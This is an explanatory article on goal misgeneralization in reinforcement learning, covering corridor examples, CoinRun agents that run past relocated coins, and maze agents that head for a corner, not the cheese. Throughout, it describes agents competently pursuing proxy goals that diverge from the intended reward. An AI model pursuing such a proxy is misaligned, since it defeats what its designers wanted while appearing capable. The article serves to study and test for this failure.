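# How test environments show whether an agent has learned to seek a place, a direction or an object

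## Why training behaviour cannot show which goal an agent has learned

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, when something desirable happens. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes in what the agent observes and returns an action. Nobody writes a goal into the policy, so anyone who wants to know the agent's goal has to infer it, usually from its behaviour alone.

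It is hard to tell from training behaviour which goal an agent has learned when the training environment is very regular. If the reward was always in the same corner, an agent that heads there quickly may have learned to go to that corner, to keep moving in one direction, or to find the object there. Researchers distinguish these goals with test environments in which they move the reward, start the agent somewhere else, shift or mirror the arena, or add lookalike objects, and then watch where the agent goes. Psychologists ran such tests on rats in mazes long before anyone ran them on software, and by 2026 researchers were running them on language-model agents and robots.

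*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simple maze task. The agent sees an 8-by-8 maze as a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. Each turn it can move up, down, left or right, and walking into a wall does nothing. Reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step gives a reward of -0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. Each episode takes place in a new maze. A level is one specific layout, including its walls, its objects and the spawn point where the agent starts. The mix of levels that the agent practises on is the training distribution. A test distribution is a different mix, which may contain situations the agent has never met. For instance, after training agents to reach one goal object, Brown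 and Young put them in mazes with two objects, often new ones. The training objective does not determine which of the two an agent will go to.

Suppose a mouse is in a maze, seen from above, with cheese in the far corner. The cheese is at the top right of the maze and at the top right of the image that the agent receives. If the mouse happens to face that way, the cheese is also straight ahead of it. These three descriptions give the position relative to the arena, the image and the agent's body. (For a rat, the surrounding room is another reference frame, since a rat can often see the laboratory beyond the maze.) While the maze and the camera stay fixed, the first two descriptions always pick out the same cell. If the image is rotated by 180 degrees, they pick out different cells, because the top right of the maze is now at the bottom left of the image. A claim that an agent seeks a place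 or a direction is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the place or direction is relative to.

### Ten cells and a coin

An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of ten cells, numbered from left to right. It can step left, step right or stay put. A coin lies in cell 10, and reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a reward on the ninth step counts for γ⁸. With γ at 0.9 that is about 0.43, and a single wasted step reduces it to 0.39. The best policy is therefore to step right from every cell.

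Such an agent might have learned any of three goals, each with its own reward function. With a place goal, it tends to reach cell 10, whatever is there, and the reward is 1 for entering that cell. With a direction goal, it tends to keep going right, with no end point, and the reward is 1 for each step right and minus 1 for each step left. With an object goal, it tends to reach the coin, wherever the coin is, and the reward is 1 for entering the coin's cell. In the training corridor, all three have the same optimal policy, which is to step right in cells 1 to 9. Because the policies match in every cell, watching more training runs would give an observer no further evidence. Longer training does not help either, because the coin's reward never favours one of the three over the others. The agent might also have learned no goal, only a habit of pressing "right" nine times.

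Suppose the coin is moved to cell 5, and the agent can walk over it without ending the twenty-step episode. An agent with the object goal goes to cell 5 and has no reason to go further. An agent with the place goal walks over the coin and stops in cell 10. An agent with the direction goal also walks over the coin and ends up pressed against the wall of cell 10, as does an agent that acts from habit. This test identifies the object goal but does not distinguish the place goal from the direction goal. Moving the coin to another cell would not help, because cell 10 is both the coin's old place and the right-hand end of the corridor. Only changing the corridor can separate the two goals.

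### Proxy goals and two ways to fail

If the designer wanted the agent to collect coins, then "go to cell 10" and "go right" are proxy goals: pursuing them earns the same reward as pursuing the intended goal in training, but not in other environments where the goals differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that learn proxy goals. They define goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than the intended reward. In a capability failure, the agent's skills break down and it no longer pursues any goal competently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a clear example of a capability failure. Their agent had learned to cross a 3D landscape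 full of obstacles and visit coloured spheres in the right order, but it got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped its view vertically.

An agent that misses a relocated coin may have learned another goal or may just be lost. To distinguish these cases in a small gridworld, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent was trying to reach some square, and they averaged the path's probability over every accessible square as the possible target. The second is that the path came from a "device", a fixed rule without a goal. They classify the behaviour as goal misgeneralization if the first explanation gives the path a higher probability and the reward is low. When they moved the goal and the agent walked to the goal's old square, the calculated probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999. It was 0.07 when they moved the start instead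 and an agent that had memorized one route got stuck.

That result is useful for telling an agent with a goal from one without. It helps less with the corridor problem, because the candidate goals were all squares, so the method could not select "keep going right". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the 2022 definition formalises goal-directedness but leaves "low reward" undefined. The computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, as Langosco and colleagues concede, so in practice researchers mostly judge competence by eye or by score.

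Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise, the case counts as a capability failure. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as doing that task well. The agent needs no inner representation of the goal or desire for it, and the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. In the training corridor, the agent's behaviour is consistent with at least three.

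### When does a level distinguish two goals?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put the idea in exact terms. Fix a level, a true goal and a proxy goal, each written as a reward function. For either goal, some policies collect the highest expected discounted reward possible in that level. These are the optimal policies, and there are often many of them, since two routes may be equally short and a policy can do as it likes once it has collected everything. Write Opt(true) and Opt(proxy) for the two sets. The level is non-distinguishing if

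Opt(proxy) ⊆ Opt(true),

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy is perfect by the proxy's standard and falls short by the true one. (The general version requires the shortfall to exceed some margin C.)

In the first kind of level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy must also be optimal for the true goal, but the reverse need not hold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it this way because they want to know whether training in a level would ever penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy, and policies that serve the true goal but neglect the proxy don't affect the answer. They call the second kind of level "possibly" distinguishing because it needs only one policy that is optimal for the proxy but not for the true goal, and the agent may have learned a different policy.

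Whether the corridor level is distinguishing depends on which goal is the true one. Suppose the true goal is the coin, which sits in cell 5 and does not block the way, and the proxy is cell 10. Any policy that reaches cell 10 as fast as possible crosses cell 5 on its fourth step, the earliest possible. Every policy optimal for "reach cell 10" is therefore optimal for "reach the coin", so the level is non-distinguishing, even though a coin-seeker and a place-seeker visibly behave differently after that step. If cell 10 is instead the true goal and the coin the proxy, the same level is distinguishing, because a coin-seeker may stop at cell 5.

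If the coin ends the episode, as it did in training, the agent cannot reach cell 10. Every policy then scores zero on the proxy, so all are equally optimal, including one that stands still in cell 1. The level is distinguishing by the definition, though a real place-seeker would presumably move right and take the coin like any other agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify mazes the same way when the only path to the proxy's corner leads through the cheese. Putting the coin in an alcove one step off cell 5 removes both problems, because fetching it then requires a detour that a place-seeker has no reason to make. Where accidental contact is hard to prevent, experimenters can estimate it. Langosco and colleagues did so in a platform game by measuring how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see.

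A simpler definition is enough for finding out what an agent has already learned. A separating level is one in which two goal hypotheses predict different behaviour, whatever the rewards. The level with the walkable coin in cell 5 meets this definition. Training on that level would not remove an agent's place goal, but the level is a fair test of whether the agent has an object goal.

A training set containing only non-separating levels does not determine which goal an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this under a symmetric and stricter condition. It counts training as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The ten-cell corridor meets even this condition. The result concerns training methods that could return any agent that is fully capable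 on the training distributions. If the second goal leads to very poor results by the first goal's standard somewhere outside those distributions, such a method may return an agent that pursues the second goal there.

The theorem shows that correct rewards do not exclude the wrong goal, but not how likely an agent is to learn it. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of the policies that fit than others. According to Shah and colleagues, which one emerges depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency towards certain solutions) and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from.

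A few distinguishing levels in the training mix may not be enough to change this, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue. Suppose rewards are scaled so that no policy can earn more than 1 in a level, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. With one alcove level in a hundred, ignoring the coin lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore end with a policy that ignores the coin.

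### The green arrow

The idea of testing for this deliberately goes back to Evan Hubinger, who was doing research at OpenAI in 2019. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposed training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives call for different behaviour. The main aim was to find a proxy that the agent pursues competently at the expense of the true reward. Hubinger followed this with a more concrete sketch on 23 September 2019. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the end, and then enters a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It may fail to cope with the larger maze, find its way to the end as intended, or navigate skilfully to the arrow. The third outcome concerned Hubinger because the agent would still be skilled at navigating but would use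 that skill to pursue the wrong objective.

Hubinger saw a risk that an experiment would demonstrate something trivial. If an experimenter makes two rewards coincide in training, it is not very surprising when the agent later follows the wrong one. Hubinger hoped for environments natural enough to avoid this objection. Mazes and corridors with a fixed reward do not really avoid it, but they are useful for showing which of the coinciding goals an agent learns.

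In the green-arrow maze, the object is the proxy and the end of the maze is the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues reversed these roles when they built a maze from the idea, making the cheese the intended goal and the corner the proxy. Which goal counts as the proxy depends on what the designer wanted, and an agent's behaviour cannot reveal that. Behaviour is also limited evidence of the agent's own goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that identifying this goal from behaviour takes strong assumptions, even in principle.

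There are four main views on what an agent learns when the reward never moves during training. The first is that it learns a direction, and the main evidence is CoinRun, a platform game in which agents run past the coin when it has been moved. The second is that it learns a place, as the maze with cheese in the corner suggests. The third is that it learns to recognize the object, or at least some feature of it such as colour or shape. The fourth is that it has no single goal, because it has learned several at once or only a habit.

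## The case for a learned direction

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end. Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle levels they have not trained on. Touching the enemies, saws or lava along the way kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The game generates each level from a number, so trainers can give an agent as many different levels as they like.

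Because the layouts differ, an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves, as it could in a ten-cell corridor. It has to learn to jump gaps and dodge enemies. But the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall and a level's length from the start. An agent therefore earns the full reward whether it heads for the coin, heads for the wall, gets away from the start or keeps going right.

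A goal of reaching a fixed position is harder to learn in CoinRun than in a corridor because of what the agent sees. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 analysis of one CoinRun agent by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, describes the input as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with the character always in the centre. The scenery moves past, so the character's position in the picture doesn't show how far it has come. The agent can recognize the end of the level only by what is visible there, and the obvious landmark is the wall. In CoinRun, then, the place hypothesis more or less means that the agent seeks the wall.

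### Running past the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the relocation test in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a later version with more CoinRun experiments. In the 2021 paper, they trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right end. Then they put the coin at random places the character could reach. The agents generally ignored it. They sometimes ran into the coin on the way, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles competently.

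The result does not depend on one team's training run. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) report that they also tested the published agent from *Understanding RL Vision*, and that it also ran past the coin. Hilton pointed out in a comment that this agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from a slightly different later version. The original has two grey squares in the corner of the picture that show the character's speed, and the later version lacks them. The test therefore changed more than the coin's position, although the agent still ran to the end.

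Shah and colleagues replicated the finding with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Their recordings, published as *CoinRun videos*, were selected at random, so they are probably not just the most striking cases. They show the agent going to the end of the level and staying there until time runs out, without receiving a reward.

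Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) give a particularly clear example in *CoinRun*. Their agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it. An agent they had retrained to seek coins went back and took the coin in the same level, which shows that the coin was still reachable.

### Coins collected by accident

Counting coins is a poor way to measure whether an agent seeks them. Armstrong and colleagues tested their ordinary agent, trained with the coin at the right end, on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, which could look like evidence of a weak object goal.

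For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues used an agent that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right while pressing down. It does not react to anything on the screen, yet it got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. They think it plausible that the whole gap comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. A character that survives longer covers more ground and so reaches more coins by chance.

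Their coin-seeking agent collected 71.70% of the coins, 16.20 points more than the simple agent. The ordinary agent's lead over the simple agent is less than a quarter of that. They made the coin-seeking agent with ACE, a proprietary algorithm that used 50 levels with moved coins, and no rewards, to produce two candidate goals. A human chose one of the goals by comparing two pictures, and the agent then trained on it.

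The trained agent collects only slightly more coins than an agent that blindly presses "right". This small gap is evidence against the object hypothesis, but it doesn't prove that the coin has no influence on the trained agent, since the two agents also differ in skill. The gap also weakens the stronger claim that the trained agent has a goal of moving right, because a coin count that blind pressing nearly matches is weak evidence of any goal. How the agent deals with obstacles on the way is better evidence.

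Koch and colleagues used a cleaner comparison, an "invisible coin" baseline in which the same agent plays with the coin hidden. Because the agent's skill is the same in both conditions, any difference must come from seeing the coin. They found that the agent misgeneralized, meaning it reached the end of the level without the coin, less often when the coin was visible. If the agent had learned only to go right, the two rates should have matched, so seeing the coin apparently had some effect on its behavior.

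There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, an agent that dies or gets stuck halfway does not count as having missed the coin, so the rate could fall without the agent collecting more coins. This would happen if an oddly placed coin confused the agent and got it killed. Second, Shah and colleagues ran the same comparison and found that their agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. The percentages from Armstrong and colleagues do not resolve the question, because they use a different baseline from the earlier paper. At most, the visible coin seems to attract some agents weakly.

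### A few moved coins during training

To test how firmly an agent learns to go right, Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin in a random position 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, then tested them all with the coin always placed at random. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it to the end. Most of the change came with the first small increases in randomization. The user adamShimi, commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, read their graph as showing that randomizing 2% of coins cut the failures to about a third.

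This is a large effect for such a small incentive. An ordinary agent collects 59% of coins anyway. At that rate, ignoring the coin in 2% of levels loses it less than 1% of the possible reward. Under the argument from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training could leave such a small loss uncorrected, but in CoinRun it mostly corrected it.

As adamShimi noticed, the graph also shows that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of randomly placed coins grew. Perhaps they had learned that the task involved more than going right, but hadn't become good enough at the rest of it. Some of the fall in misgeneralization may therefore have occurred because agents never reached the end, rather than because they had learned to seek the coin.

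Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Spreading coins over the rightmost 20% was enough for the agent to learn to collect them anywhere in the level, including the left-hand parts where it had never seen one. They call this mild diversity, which is true of the distance but not of the share of levels affected. They placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so the range contained only three positions (80, 90 and 100%). About two thirds of the training levels would then have had the coin short of the end, far more than 2%.

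This result also shows that the network and training method can produce an agent that picks out a coin and goes to it. The agent that ignored the coin had the same network and training method, and differed only in the levels it was trained on.

### Going right or going to the wall

Moving the coin provides evidence against the object goal, but the agent could still have learned either to reach the end of the level or to go right. Researchers often treat these two explanations as one. *Institutional AI* (2026) says CoinRun agents have "directional preferences" and in the next sentence describes them as heading for the end of the level. Koch and colleagues also used both descriptions in 2021. In an ordinary level, as in the ten-cell corridor, both kinds of agent finish at the wall.

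For the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character can walk through. An agent that seeks the wall should stay there or come back after passing through it, while an agent that goes right should carry on. They recorded 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

A weakness of the test is that an agent seeking the wall might still overshoot it. In training, touching the coin beside the wall ended the episode, so the agent never had to learn to stop there. Whether the agent turns back is therefore more informative than whether it overshoots. The picture extends to both sides of the character, so the wall should have stayed in view for a while after the agent passed it, but the agent kept going right. A goal of moving right explains this more easily than a goal of reaching the wall.

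The same experiments gave a different result for the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, this estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a small deduction for delay. Training uses the estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The policy doesn't use them to choose actions, so it and the critic can disagree.

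Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels most influenced the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally be. The policy then moved the character past that spot.

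So one network had learned two proxies. The critic used the wall as a sign that the reward was near, because in training it always was. The policy had learned only to keep going right. Anyone who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent was seeking the wall, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly all 114 times.

### Whether the agent registers the coin

An agent cannot seek an object that its network does not detect. The evidence on whether CoinRun agents detect the coin is mixed. In a middle layer of their network, Hilton and colleagues found a pattern of activity that responds to coins, alongside others that respond to saws, platforms and left-facing walls. Coins also affected the critic, which estimates the chance of success. *Understanding RL Vision* describes an episode in which this estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified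 a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin.

jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins. The coin now generally added nothing to the critic's estimate, and no single pattern responded to coins regardless of their surroundings. They called some of these results inconclusive, and Hilton's comment about the two versions of the game applies here as well. Still, a plausible reading is that the network had learned to detect something like "coin at the end of a level", and that a coin on its own in the middle of a level only partly matched.

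In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent with the coin at the right end of the level and tested it in 1,000 levels with moved coins. When the agent was uncertain which action to take, a second agent, which had trained on moved coins, chose for it. If the first agent had detected anything unusual about a coin in the middle of a level, the second should have taken over there, but it rarely did. It took over most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the first agent realizes only at that point that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that the training levels ended there, so the policy had never had to choose an action in front of a bare wall.

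Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the second agent should take over. The controller that received the game picture switched to the second agent 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other controller received only the activity in the first agent's second-to-last layer. It switched less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. They conclude that the first agent's internal state does not appear to represent the coin.

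That conclusion may be a little strong. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so asking for help at ledges worked very well, and a controller that had learned to do this would gain little from detecting a faint trace of the coin. The conclusion is also compatible with what Hilton and colleagues found, since they looked at an earlier layer. A network could detect the coin in an early layer and discard the information before choosing an action, because in training the right action near the coin was the same as everywhere else.

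### Why going right might be easier to learn

jbkjr and Langosco think the direction wins because it is simple in terms of actions: the policy only has to move as far right as possible. To seek the coin, it would have to find the coin in the picture and work out how to reach it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post that summarizes a discussion between two researchers at a summer school, offers a reason why simplicity might matter. A simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters and leaves the rest free to vary. More of the possible networks therefore pursue it, and training is more likely to end up at one of them.

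The post presents this as an untested intuition. One reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how many networks fit the goal. That would also fit CoinRun. An agent that happens to move right more often early in training will reach more coins, so training can reinforce moving right before the network has learned what a coin looks like. Once the agent reaches nearly every coin that way, it has little to gain from recognizing them.

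### Which "right" the agent learned

If the agent did learn a direction, it could be either the right of the level or the right of the picture. The camera in CoinRun never turns, so the two are always the same, and neither moving the coin nor opening the wall shows which one the agent learned.

An agent that seems to have learned to go right might instead have learned to move away from the start, because the character always started at the left. This seems unlikely for the agents that Koch and colleagues trained. Their network has no memory and receives one picture at a time, so once the start is out of view, it has no record of where the start was. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained does have a memory and could in principle keep track. A footnote in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* points to a remedy, which is to start the agent somewhere other than the left edge or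 put the end of the level somewhere other than the right edge. Starting in the middle would not be enough, because both directions would then lead away from the start.

A habit of pressing "right" is the hardest alternative to exclude. The agent times its jumps and avoids enemies, but it could do this with a fixed preference for "right" and a set of learned reactions to obstacles, without any tendency to get anywhere in particular. A level in which the only route to the right begins with a long walk to the left would help test for this habit. If the agent took the detour, it would be doing more than following a habit. If it stayed pressed against whatever blocked its way right, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might only lack practice at going left.

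Nobody appears to have published a test of CoinRun agents in mirrored levels, where the character starts at the right end and the wall and the coin are at the left. An agent that goes right would stay where it started, while one that seeks the far wall or tries to get away from the start would run left. The result would be informative only if the agent could still jump and dodge in the mirrored scenery, which none of the CoinRun experiments has checked.

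## The case for a learned place

An agent can finish a CoinRun level by pressing "right" and reacting to whatever is in the way. This rarely works in a maze, because the route to a corner usually leads away from it in places. An agent that reliably reaches the corner in mazes it has never seen must be doing more than pressing one or two buttons. Mazes where the cheese was always in one corner therefore provide some of the best evidence that agents can learn to seek a place.

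Langosco and colleagues built such a test from the maze game in Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. The agent is a mouse that earns a reward by reaching a piece of cheese. In the original game, the cheese lies at a random spot. The researchers fixed it in the top-right corner, trained an agent on 100,000 mazes, and then tested the agent with the cheese in random places again. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

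The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall between areas that are already connected. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two squares, apart from doubling back. In all but the smallest mazes, that route probably includes some steps down or left, so an agent that only moved up or right would get stuck in a dead end. Maze agents face a long detour in almost every level, which CoinRun agents never did.

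Langosco and colleagues call what the maze agent learned a "location proxy" and what the CoinRun agent learned a "directional proxy". They don't describe a maze test like the one with the open end wall in CoinRun, so the maze label is based on where the agent ended up.

### How far the cheese had to move

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region at the top right, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with a wider region did better when the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers report that agents kept using position until the region was "quite large", which somewhat surprised them because going to the corner no longer guaranteed the reward. They don't give an exact width at which agents began to follow the cheese.

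Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied one agent from this set, trained with a region 5 squares wide, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, depending partly on how close the cheese was. Alex Turner, a co-author, compared 15 agents in a separate post. The agent trained with a one-square region never went out of its way for the cheese, and the agent with a two-square region rarely did. The others all did so at least sometimes, and in one maze the agent with a 14-square region crossed the whole level to get it. The cheese therefore began to affect behavior at a width of about 2 or 3 squares, and position continued to affect it at much larger widths.

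It makes sense that position stays useful for so long, because an agent can earn nearly the full reward by heading for the corner and looking for the cheese once it is close. This works even with a region 5 squares wide, where the cheese is in the exact corner in perhaps one level in ten. This kind of training penalizes going to the exact corner, but not going to the general area first.

The width of the region is also hard to interpret because the mazes vary in size. A region 5 squares wide covers 4% of a 25-by-25 maze but 15% of a 13-by-13 one. A region 16 squares wide covers 41% of the larger maze and all of the smaller one, so by the end of the sweep agents were training on many mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

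Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the sweep up to a width of 10, with shorter training, and found the same trend. They also tried to correct a second set of agents partway through training. They had GPT-4, a language model, compare pairs of runs in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, turned its preferences into a new reward, and resumed training in the original mazes. This helped at seven widths, most at width 4, but not at width 1. At width 1 the region is a single square, so the cheese is always in the corner and the agent can never do what the new reward would penalize.

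Three reasons have been suggested for why agents learn position first: position may be simpler to learn, the cheese may not stand out, or the agent may have easy access to its coordinates. The last reason doesn't quite fit, because the Procgen agent receives a picture and no coordinates. However, the later layers of its network have separate weights for each part of the picture, so "top right of the picture" may still be easy to learn.

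### Cheese in the Corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the test in 2025 as an environment called Cheese in the Corner, this time with the cheese usually at the top left. Each maze is 13 by 13 squares, or 15 by 15 with its border. The agent receives three grids of ones and zeros, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. An agent can hardly overlook cheese that has its own grid, yet many agents still learned to go to the corner. Poor visibility can't be the only reason agents prefer the position to the cheese.

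The walls are also simpler than in Procgen. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, so a maze can have open areas and several routes to the same square. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so even a perfect agent would fail to reach it in about 18% of levels where it is in the corner and about 7% of levels where it can be anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mixtures of these two kinds of level and varied the share with the cheese placed anywhere from 0.001% to 10%. They also tried 0% and 100%. Under ordinary training, where the mixture stays fixed, agents went on seeking the corner until the share reached about 10%. That was the highest share they tried short of 100%, so the result is a rough one. (Methods that pick out levels where the agent does badly managed with 1% or less.)

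The researchers also checked that the agents were not simply lost. Agents trained with few off-corner levels still scored well when the cheese was in the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, they often went to the corner anyway. One would expect both results from a competent agent with a place goal.

The 10% figure is much higher than the 2% that removed most of the problem in CoinRun, so no single percentage is safe for all environments. The gap doesn't show that a place is harder to unlearn than a direction, because the two experiments also differ in their games, levels and training settings.

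An agent apparently needs to see the cheese both often enough and far enough from the corner. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the off-corner cheese to a square region around the corner and varied its width. Ordinary training gave low scores at every width, even 13, which covers the whole maze, most likely because the share of off-corner levels was too small for the width to make a difference. In the Procgen sweep, the region applied to every level, and widening it helped.

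### A map of 122 cheese positions

An average score is weak evidence of what an agent has learned. Suppose two agents each get the cheese in half of the test levels. One might succeed whenever the cheese is in the half of the maze nearer the corner, while the other's successes and failures are scattered all over the maze. The first agent still depends on position, while the second probably seeks the cheese but isn't skilled enough to reach it every time.

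To see such differences, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels with the same walls and starting square, one with the cheese in each square not occupied by a wall or the mouse. They ran the agent for 512 steps in each level, enough for at least four attempts, and coloured each square by the agent's average score when the cheese was there.

Only the cheese moves, so an easier layout or a luckier start cannot explain differences between squares. The map also helps identify accidental pickups, which made the coin counts in CoinRun hard to interpret. If an agent ignored the cheese and walked to the corner, its pickups would form a line on the map from the starting square to the corner.

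Agents trained with more off-corner levels succeeded at a larger share of the 122 positions. Some maps also had what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call "blind spots", positions where an agent failed even though it succeeded at others. So an agent can have a good average and still fail consistently when the cheese is in particular places.

The maps come from one layout and the first of eight training runs for each method. They show whether the agent got the cheese, but not where it went when it failed. To confirm a place goal, one would want a second map showing where the agent ended up each time it failed.

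### Up and right, or to the corner?

Turner notes that the mouse in the Procgen maze starts in the bottom-left corner. In training, the cheese was in the top-right corner. An agent ends up in the same place whether it seeks the top-right corner, tries to get as far up and right as it can, or tries to get as far as possible from its starting point.

One analysis by Mini and colleagues illustrates the problem. For each square of a maze, they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the agent assigned to the n moves leading directly there from the start, and calculated their geometric mean:

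(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This makes near and far squares comparable. If the agent gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9 whether the path has five steps or fifty. The values were higher for squares closer to the path from the bottom left to the top right. A place goal would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to go up and right.

In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse starts on a random open square, which rules out some alternatives to a learned place. An agent that had learned to get far from its start would go the wrong way whenever it started near the top left. An agent that had learned to travel a fixed distance up and left would usually stop in the wrong place or run into the edge.

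However, a random start does not rule out a direction goal here, because an agent that tries to get as far up and left as possible will head for the top-left corner from any start. Distinguishing a place goal from a direction goal would require moving the usual cheese position away from the edges or extending the maze past the old corner.

The walls rule out the simplest version of the direction goal, in which the agent only ever moves up or left. In the remaining version, the agent can plan a detour and tries to end up as far up and left as it can, which in these mazes amounts to seeking the corner.

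### The corner of the maze and the corner of the picture

Every maze in Cheese in the Corner has the same size and border, so its top-left square is always in the same cell of the grids that the agent receives. This environment therefore can't show whether the agent measures position relative to the maze or relative to those grids.

Procgen is more helpful because its mazes vary in size, as the Mini team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, points out. Nait El Barj and Sautory mention that the picture contains wall padding. If the padding surrounds the smaller mazes on all sides, their top-right corners are closer to the middle of the picture. An agent that finds the corner in mazes of every size cannot be heading for one fixed point in the picture. It might be looking for the corner of the maze, or going as far towards the top right of the picture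 as the walls allow. Varying the size does not show which, because the maze is always the same way up.

Turner's post also reports that the agent was drawn more strongly to the top right when the maze had a path all the way to its top-right corner than when the nearest reachable square was lower down. If the agent were only seeking the most top-right square it could reach, the extra path should have changed its destination but not necessarily the strength of the pull. The network may therefore be comparing positions with a fixed point, but this result doesn't establish whether that point belongs to the maze or to the picture.

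Turner then recorded the network's internal activity for a maze with such a path and for the same maze without it, and subtracted one from the other. Adding this difference to the network's activity elsewhere in the maze often drew the mouse to the corner. But when Turner added the difference from a small maze to the network's activity in a larger one, the mouse went to the middle of the larger maze. Turner does not explain why, but the network may have stored the corner as a position in the picture, since the small maze's corner could then fall well inside the larger maze. This is a single example, though, and in another maze the same technique seemed to push the mouse up and then right, which is closer to following a direction.

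### Seeking the corner or following familiar routes

The agent might also have learned which way to turn at the kinds of fork it met in training, without any tendency to reach the corner itself. Those turns usually led to the corner, so the agent would do well on familiar routes and go wrong elsewhere.

The agent cannot have memorized whole routes, since the test mazes are new and the Procgen network has no memory of its earlier steps. But the mouse always started in the same corner of the Procgen mazes, so a trained agent would have had little practice in side passages off the main route. A good test would start it in one of these passages and see whether it found its way back.

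Some of Turner's diagrams come close to this test. They show which moves the network would prefer if the mouse were at each open square. In one maze, the preferred moves lead away from the cheese and converge on a single square near the top right, which suggests more than a habit of following one route. But that square is a dead end below the corner, and in the right-hand column the agent turned downward, away from the corner.

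This agent had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, so it may have made that turn because it had learned to seek the general area. Neither a goal of reaching the exact corner nor a tendency to go up and right explains the turn. Such cases seem unusual, as *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that the agent very rarely goes anywhere other than the cheese or the corner.

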